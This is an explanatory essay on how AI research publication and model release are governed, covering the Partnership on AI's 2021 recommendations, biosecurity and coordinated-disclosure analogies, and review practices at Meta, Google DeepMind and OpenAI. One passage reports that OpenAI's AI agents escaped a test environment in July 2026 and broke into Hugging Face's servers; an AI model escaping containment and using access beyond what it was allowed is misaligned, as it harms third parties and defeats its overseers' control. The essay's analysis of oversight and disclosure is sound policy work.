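The Partnership on AI encouraged AI researchers to explore whether they needed a board like the US biosecurity board, preferably before an AI equivalent of the anthrax attacks. But it questioned how effective such a board would be. AI research is global, while the biosecurity board was a US body. And because that board reversed its decision, nobody found out whether the researchers and journals would have followed its original advice.

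That second doubt is reasonable, although Tu reports that Fouchier and Kawaoka initially accepted redaction, and neither paper appeared for more than four months. The board's reversal is weak evidence against it, since its members had new manuscripts and new information. Its independence is a bigger concern. The National Institutes of Health had funded the research and managed the board, and one member alleged that it chose speakers who favoured publication. Ehrlich proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget and limited the role of any agency that had funded the work under review. An AI board would need a similar rule for companies, which pay for much of the research it would judge. Ehrlich noted in 2014 that the biosecurity board had not met since 2012, though PAI still described it as an active body in 2021.

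PAI also suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, as biologists do with work on microorganisms. People work at an open bench at biosafety level 1, but at level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, they need special clothing and enter through an airlock. A paper's level could help funders decide what to support and venues decide which papers need extra review.

PAI's list of possible warning signs included research that makes an activity much easier to scale, affects vulnerable groups, departs radically from common methods, or imitates "humans or human capabilities", which a large part of AI does. Biologists can also assign a level to a known organism from the disease it causes, but a new AI method may have no comparable history. PAI said its list was incomplete, and it did not define the levels.

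### Telling the people who can fix the problem

Computer security researchers usually delay publication instead of censoring it. In a practice called coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software, or to a coordinating body. The company confirms the flaw and prepares a fix before the public hears about it.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosing security flaws after a short delay suits software. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might also have found the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret for longer would achieve little. AI researchers borrowed this reasoning during the GPT-2 debate. Aaron Gokaslan, who had put a replica of the model online, told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in computer security often last only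 about a month, and criticised OpenAI for waiting much longer.

A short delay is useful only if somebody can fix the problem. The Partnership on AI gave the example of realistic fake video, which exploits human eyesight, so there is no obvious company to notify. Researchers could tell people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that, and checking the claims would take effort and might look like gatekeeping. Even asking around could reveal that the technique exists. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch.

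Even in computing, disclosure becomes difficult when many companies are involved. When researchers found Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of a huge number of computers, the chipmakers decided whom to tell. TechTarget reports that the software company Red Hat did not officially hear about them until the end of November, after some competitors had already met to discuss the flaws. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such reports, testified to the Senate that disclosure involving many companies "remains unsolved".

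Coordinated disclosure works better for AI research that finds flaws in software, because the software's makers can fix them. Aspen Digital has proposed "Responsible Advanced Access", a practice based on coordinated disclosure, for AI models with strong cyber capabilities. Capacity is still a problem. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues for national and international coordination, partly because AI can now find flaws and many organisations still run old, unsupported systems.

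### The argument for restriction

The argument for holding a paper back has five premises:

- Publication would give people who want to misuse the work something they lack.
- They would not soon get it from somewhere else.
- Defenders can use the delay.
- Reviewers can recognise dangerous work.
- The benefits lost are smaller than the harm prevented.

A government that spreads disinformation may employ good AI researchers and not need the paper, while a small-time scammer may be unable to turn it into a working tool. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention Face2Face, a method for changing people's facial expressions in video, which nobody had made into an easy-to-use product three years after its invention. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should consider all possible wrongdoers, including those with less talent and computing power than a government. This seems right, because withholding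 a paper can hinder misuse even if only some people fall between the two extremes. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that a lack of misuse so far is not very reassuring, because one convenient app could change that, and people generally cannot undo wider access to a technology.

If there is enough demand for a technology, another group will probably develop and release it anyway. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, give this as a reason to doubt that restriction works. Groups that ignore an agreement to hold back may also gain a competitive advantage. Students released a replica of GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced it was withholding the full model. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the chance that somebody else will publish, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.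 This is a good way to design a common norm, but it is less helpful to a laboratory acting alone, because the effect of its restraint lasts only until another group publishes.

Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that even a temporary delay can make a substantial difference if people use it to build defences. For many kinds of AI misuse, however, good defences may not exist. Attackers can adapt to detection software, which is the defence usually suggested. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study defences against such articles. When they filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Detecting cloned voices might require companies to monitor private calls.

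Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. But if no defence is likely, a short delay only postpones the harm. Their point about social weaknesses therefore supports long restrictions better than short ones, but long restrictions are the hardest to maintain when others can rediscover the result.

Ovadya and Whittlestone describe several ways reviewers could miss a danger. Two harmless papers may become dangerous in combination, or a field may advance in steps so small that none looks alarming. Sometimes a field's ordinary goal is open to misuse. For example, a program that converses convincingly can support people or manipulate them. The two NeurIPS committees agreed on only three flagged papers, which is another reason to doubt that reviewers would spot dangers reliably, though the committees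 were flagging all kinds of ethical problems. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the field should be ready to assess whole strands of research, which would help reviewers notice gradual progress.

Holding research back can sacrifice benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and economic growth, which Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out of their analysis. A paper that helps attackers more than defenders may therefore still be worth publishing. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restriction could also give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. They think established institutions for making publication decisions could reduce this danger, partly by stopping laboratories from citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy.

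AI researchers consider some components of their work more important to share than others. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 they contacted in September and October 2019, 524 (17 percent) answered at least some questions. While 84 percent of respondents said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 percent said the same of the trained model.

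In the same survey, 59 percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should review work before publication (20 percent strongly and 39 percent somewhat). The question defined review as serious, informed discussion of the ethics of publishing, so the result does not show that most researchers would let a panel block a paper. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. Still, researchers who publish at these conferences seem less hostile to review than the reaction to GPT-2 suggested.

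Discussing misuse may also give attackers ideas, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard. They note that avoiding this hazard can conflict with defence. For example, telephone companies may not make it harder to fake a caller's number until the public is worried about voice cloning, but the same publicity could give scammers the idea. The danger is probably greatest when a misuse is easy to carry out but not obvious. Further discussion of well-known misuses, such as faking a politician's speech, will teach attackers very little.

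### A test case: AI-designed proteins

Companies that make DNA to order often check orders for sequences similar to those of known dangerous organisms. In the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience describes how the company tested this screening with Microsoft. The two companies found that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to get past some screening systems, and they developed a process to find and reduce such risks. They released a report in 2024, after long discussion of whether it was safe to publish, and the Microsoft-led study appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

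The argument for a delay was unusually strong here. An attacker could have learned from detailed results which changes defeat the screening. Unlike with fake video, there was also an industry group to notify, a consortium on screening with more than 40 member companies. Rediscovery was harder to prevent. Others could have run a similar test because biologists share many AI tools openly, and some developers post them online without going through a journal.

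Diggans said that reviewers' opinions about what was dangerous varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious had outsized influence, because authors tend to remove information until every reviewer is satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreements by experiment, since that would have meant making the proteins to see whether they worked as weapons. A venue that adopts PAI's sixth recommendation would therefore need a rule for handling disagreement, or its most cautious reviewer would in effect have a veto.

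EvolutionaryScale, a company that develops AI models of proteins, asked outside experts to focus on concrete, immediate risks, and they reached agreement fairly easily. The clear instructions may have helped, though they also steered the experts away from the speculative risks that are hardest to judge. The company removed millions of viral sequences from one model's training data, which made the model worse at some tasks, such as predicting how well a virus will thrive. Vaccine researchers use such models, so the precaution also made the model less useful for defending against viruses.

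At the same workshop, Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, argued for open access to low-risk biological tools and progressively stricter checks for riskier ones. Yassif warned that academics and small start-ups could not afford to run such a system and that governments would have to help pay for it. In 2012, when the biosecurity board gave up on redacting the bird flu papers, it urged the US government to build a similar system.

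## What AI laboratories did

Conference reviewers see a paper only after the research is finished, and they never see a model that a company releases without a paper. The Partnership on AI therefore addressed its third and fourth recommendations to research leaders, who can step in much earlier.

### Reviewing research from the first idea

PAI asked leaders to start reviewing possible harms when their teams first discuss an idea, while plans are still easy to change. PAI thought conferences and journals would then rarely need to withhold papers.

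PAI gave examples of harm that more thought might have prevented. In 2016 Microsoft suspended Tay, a Twitter chatbot, less than 24 hours after launch because the bot had picked up abusive language from users. In 2020 MIT withdrew an image dataset whose labels included slurs. The MIT case supports PAI's argument better, because anyone who searched the labels would have found the slurs, whereas Tay's designers had to predict how strangers would behave.

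The Partnership on AI (PAI) said research leaders could set up a formal approval process or ask their researchers about consequences at regular meetings, with more thorough reviews for major advances and high-stakes applications. It suggested seminars in which some people imagine harmful uses and others look for remedies. It also suggested adding a social scientist to the team and consulting groups the technology might harm. PAI's project page offered draft questions for researchers, including why they might, a year later, regret having published and why they might regret not publishing.

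PAI also wanted leaders to describe their reviews publicly so that others could learn from them. Some companies already had internal reviews in 2021, but they revealed so little that outsiders often could not tell whether or at what stage the reviewers considered effects on society. Google, for instance, had published only a high-level outline.

PAI warned that researchers will avoid a slow internal review process, and that small organisations lack the resources for an elaborate one. It proposed identifying low-risk work quickly so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Reviewers inside a company also have reasons to favour or oppose publication that have little to do with whether the research is dangerous, such as gaining reputation or keeping an advance from competitors.

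### Why PAI did not rely on institutional review boards

Universities already have committees that can stop a study. In the United States, institutional review boards check that federally funded research treats its participants ethically, and some people had called for similar boards for AI.

PAI doubted that existing review boards could adequately assess AI research. For example, a company that trains a facial recognition system on photographs collected by someone else may not need a board's approval if it uses its own money. A university team doing the same work might be exempt because the data is second-hand. A board that did review the project would generally consider risks to the people in the photographs, but not to the people the police might later track.

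Lawmakers could extend the boards to private companies, but would also have to change the boards' purpose. PAI added that countries run such boards very differently and that the boards take a lot of time and money. It accepted that its own informal reviews would be less rigorous, and saw them partly as practice for designing stricter ones.

### Commending people who find harms

Besides fearing rejection, researchers may keep quiet about risks because funders or clients might withdraw, or because a competitor might publish first during a long review. PAI asked leaders to support people who raise concerns anyway and to treat this as a valuable role. The recommendation is very easy to adopt, but it is the vaguest of the six. PAI did not propose any protection for an employee whose concerns are unwelcome.

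### Telling adoption from resemblance

A laboratory may cite the white paper, follow similar practices without citing it, or restrict publication for another reason, such as competition. Only a citation is direct evidence of influence, though a laboratory may cite a document to support a decision it has already made. Similar practices are weaker evidence because PAI took several of its ideas from what laboratories were already doing, including OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2.

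In *OPT* (2022), a paper on a language model with 175 billion parameters, Meta's researchers wrote that they were following the recommendations for individual researchers from the "Partnership for AI", with a link to the white paper, as well as guidance from a US standards agency. They published their code and a logbook of the training, including how much computing they used and how much human work it took to keep the system running when hardware failed. They estimated the model's carbon emissions at 75 tons, or roughly twice that with trial runs and downtime.

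This is close to what PAI asked for in its first recommendation. The team also reported unflattering results, including that OPT was more likely to produce toxic text than GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the same size. For the wider social risks of language models, it mostly cited earlier work, which suits a model meant to replicate GPT-3. *OPT* does not cite PAI's recommendations to research leadership, and it does not describe an early review of the project's consequences.

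Meta gave the full model only to researchers, under a non-commercial licence, and called the technology premature for commercial use. But it cited PAI as a reason to disclose more, which is a fair reading of the white paper.

### Internal review at Google and DeepMind

In December 2020, five months before the white paper came out, a dispute over Google's review of research papers became public. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and academics about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from web text. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked Google to tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and offered to arrange a leaving date if Google would not meet this and other conditions. Google replied that it accepted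 her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, said that the paper was submitted for review a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters at Google answered that the company did not normally enforce the two-week rule, and they considered the decision censorship. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics" that year and had asked researchers not to portray its technology negatively in at least three papers.

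The dispute between Google and Gebru took place before the white paper existed, so it cannot show whether Google adopted it. It does show that internal reviewers can decide what happens to a paper about harm without much concern for the harm itself. The Partnership on AI did not name Gebru, but it wrote that recent events had raised concerns about corporate influence on research. It suggested that authors disclose any edits their employer made to a paper, though it did not know how anyone would enforce this.

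DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, has published a much fuller account of a review. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company decided what to do with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations, considering their effects on society as well as research ethics. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists and security experts, and they could suggest areas of research to change or slow down.

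DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outside experts on AlphaFold, in fields such as biosecurity and human rights. They persuaded the company that the system would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, since many practical barriers remained. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but on the experts' advice it included them with clear labels. The committee then endorsed open-source code and a free database, which had grown to over 200 million predicted structures by 2022.

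DeepMind came close to following the third recommendation, because it consulted people from several disciplines, acted on their advice and published what it had learned. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues mention PAI as one of the bodies whose standards DeepMind had helped to develop, but they don't mention the white paper. The case was also an easy one, because the experts mostly favoured openness and publishing AlphaFold brought DeepMind great prestige. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues name no project that the committee slowed or stopped, so their account shows little about what happened when safety and the company's interests conflicted.

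Belias (2024) reports in *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* that by 2024 a Responsibility and Safety Council was evaluating Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, which the company published that year, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) concluded that the next version of the protein system was safe to release, with most of its capabilities available free through a server. A server gives the developer more control than downloadable code does, both over misuse and over a valuable product. Google's parent company owns a drug-discovery business, so the form of release alone does not show whether safety or commercial interest mattered more.

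### Internal review at OpenAI

OpenAI now reviews its models at several stages under its *Preparedness Framework*. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, the company requires safeguards even if it does not plan to release the model.

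In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, an aspiration. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

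OpenAI follows much of the third recommendation, since it intervenes before release and has published its rules. But the rules apply to models and training runs, while PAI wanted leaders to ask about consequences when researchers were still discussing ideas. By the time a model is ready for a safety test, the developer has already spent a great deal on it.

OpenAI's staff had given feedback on the white paper, but a serious incident and legal requirements are likelier reasons for the company's actions than voluntary advice from 2021. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

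Other developers have comparable policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development, scheduled evaluations during training, and internal and external oversight. Like OpenAI's rules, these policies mainly address what a model can do and seldom what someone might learn from a paper.

### How laboratories released models after GPT-2

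In June 2020, OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets other people's programs send text to the model and receive its reply. It never published the model's parameters. OpenAI gave three reasons for using an API: selling access would help pay for research, small businesses lacked the hardware to run such a large model, and the company could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled the service. The last reason is sound, because a company can cut off an abusive customer but cannot take back parameters it has published. Safety was only one of the three reasons, though, and OpenAI made this choice before PAI published its recommendations.

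OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, discussed the model's possible harms at length but gave no details of its size, training data, training method or computing power. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. OpenAI thus followed PAI's recommendation to discuss downstream consequences but not its recommendation to report the amount of computing used.

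Meta continued to share parameters with researchers. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and considered applications for access case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them. Meta had screened the applicants but could not control what people did with the files once they had them. In July it released the next version and made the parameters openly available for most commercial uses.

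Anthropic took a more targeted approach in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The company first gave access to selected organisations that build or maintain important software. Much as in coordinated disclosure, they could use the delay to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The restriction had a good safety argument, but it also gave the selected organisations a powerful commercial tool before their competitors.

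### When safety is a cover for secrecy

PAI and Crootof had both foreseen that outsiders would be unable to tell whether a company was withholding its training method for fear of misuse or to protect trade secrets. A company may also have both motives.

Google DeepMind's reported publication policy is a fairly clear example of secrecy for commercial reasons. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The report, as summarised in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), described an attempt to stop competitors from benefiting from DeepMind's research. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

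The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the company held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Seven people may not be typical, but the reported pattern is hard to explain as concern about misuse, because a paper's danger to the public does not depend on whether it embarrasses Google. Withholding evidence of a model's flaws also makes it harder for outsiders to study and reduce harm, which was one of PAI's main arguments for openness.

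Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Those rules reportedly applied to generative AI. A year earlier, DeepMind had already chosen to offer most of AlphaFold 3's capabilities through a server.

PAI had also worried that talented young researchers would avoid laboratories with strict reviews because they needed publications for their careers. DeepMind's recent experience is consistent with this. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. The head of Zeki Data, which compiled the figures, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules. Staff also mentioned higher pay elsewhere, low morale and pressure to build products.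 A quarter of those who left in the latest year went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI. Both companies also keep much of their work secret, so the freedom to publish was probably not the main attraction for most of those who joined them.

Outsiders can look for some signs that a restriction is genuinely about safety. The developer should be able to name the misuse it fears, explain what defenders will do during the delay, and say what would lead it to publish. It should also let independent experts see what it is withholding. Anthropic's restriction does fairly well on helping defenders, since the chosen organisations could repair their software. The embargo reported at DeepMind had a time limit of six months, but that fixed period has no obvious connection to any particular danger.

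### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

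The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

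OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can legitimately dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even if that person works on safety. But the researchers also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid it. A clear rule on what employees may tell outside evaluators would probably help them more than a commendation.

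The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside. The arrangements include procedures for settling disputes and publishing findings. This is a substantial step towards outside scrutiny, but it does not establish why the researchers lost their jobs.

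### PAI's move from publication to deployment

PAI wrote in 2021 that AI companies needed common safety protocols for deploying products, like those in aviation. It followed up in October 2023 with draft guidance for foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many uses. The advice depended on how capable a model was and whether the developer planned to release it as open files, through an API, only inside the company or for research. For the most capable models, PAI recommended that developers start with staged release and restricted access, and consider open release only once they were confident they could manage the risks.

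The white paper had treated restriction as a rare exception, but PAI's 2023 guidance made it the starting point for the most capable models. The two positions are compatible, since most research does not involve such models, but PAI had moved closer to OpenAI's existing practice and further from Meta, which made LLaMA's successor openly available.

In August 2026, the project page for PAI's work on publication still presented the six recommendations from 2021. On that page, PAI continued to describe its list of release options and its questions about risk as "works-in-progress" and to invite comments. It also noted that the guide for researchers still lacked a taxonomy of the harms that AI research could cause.
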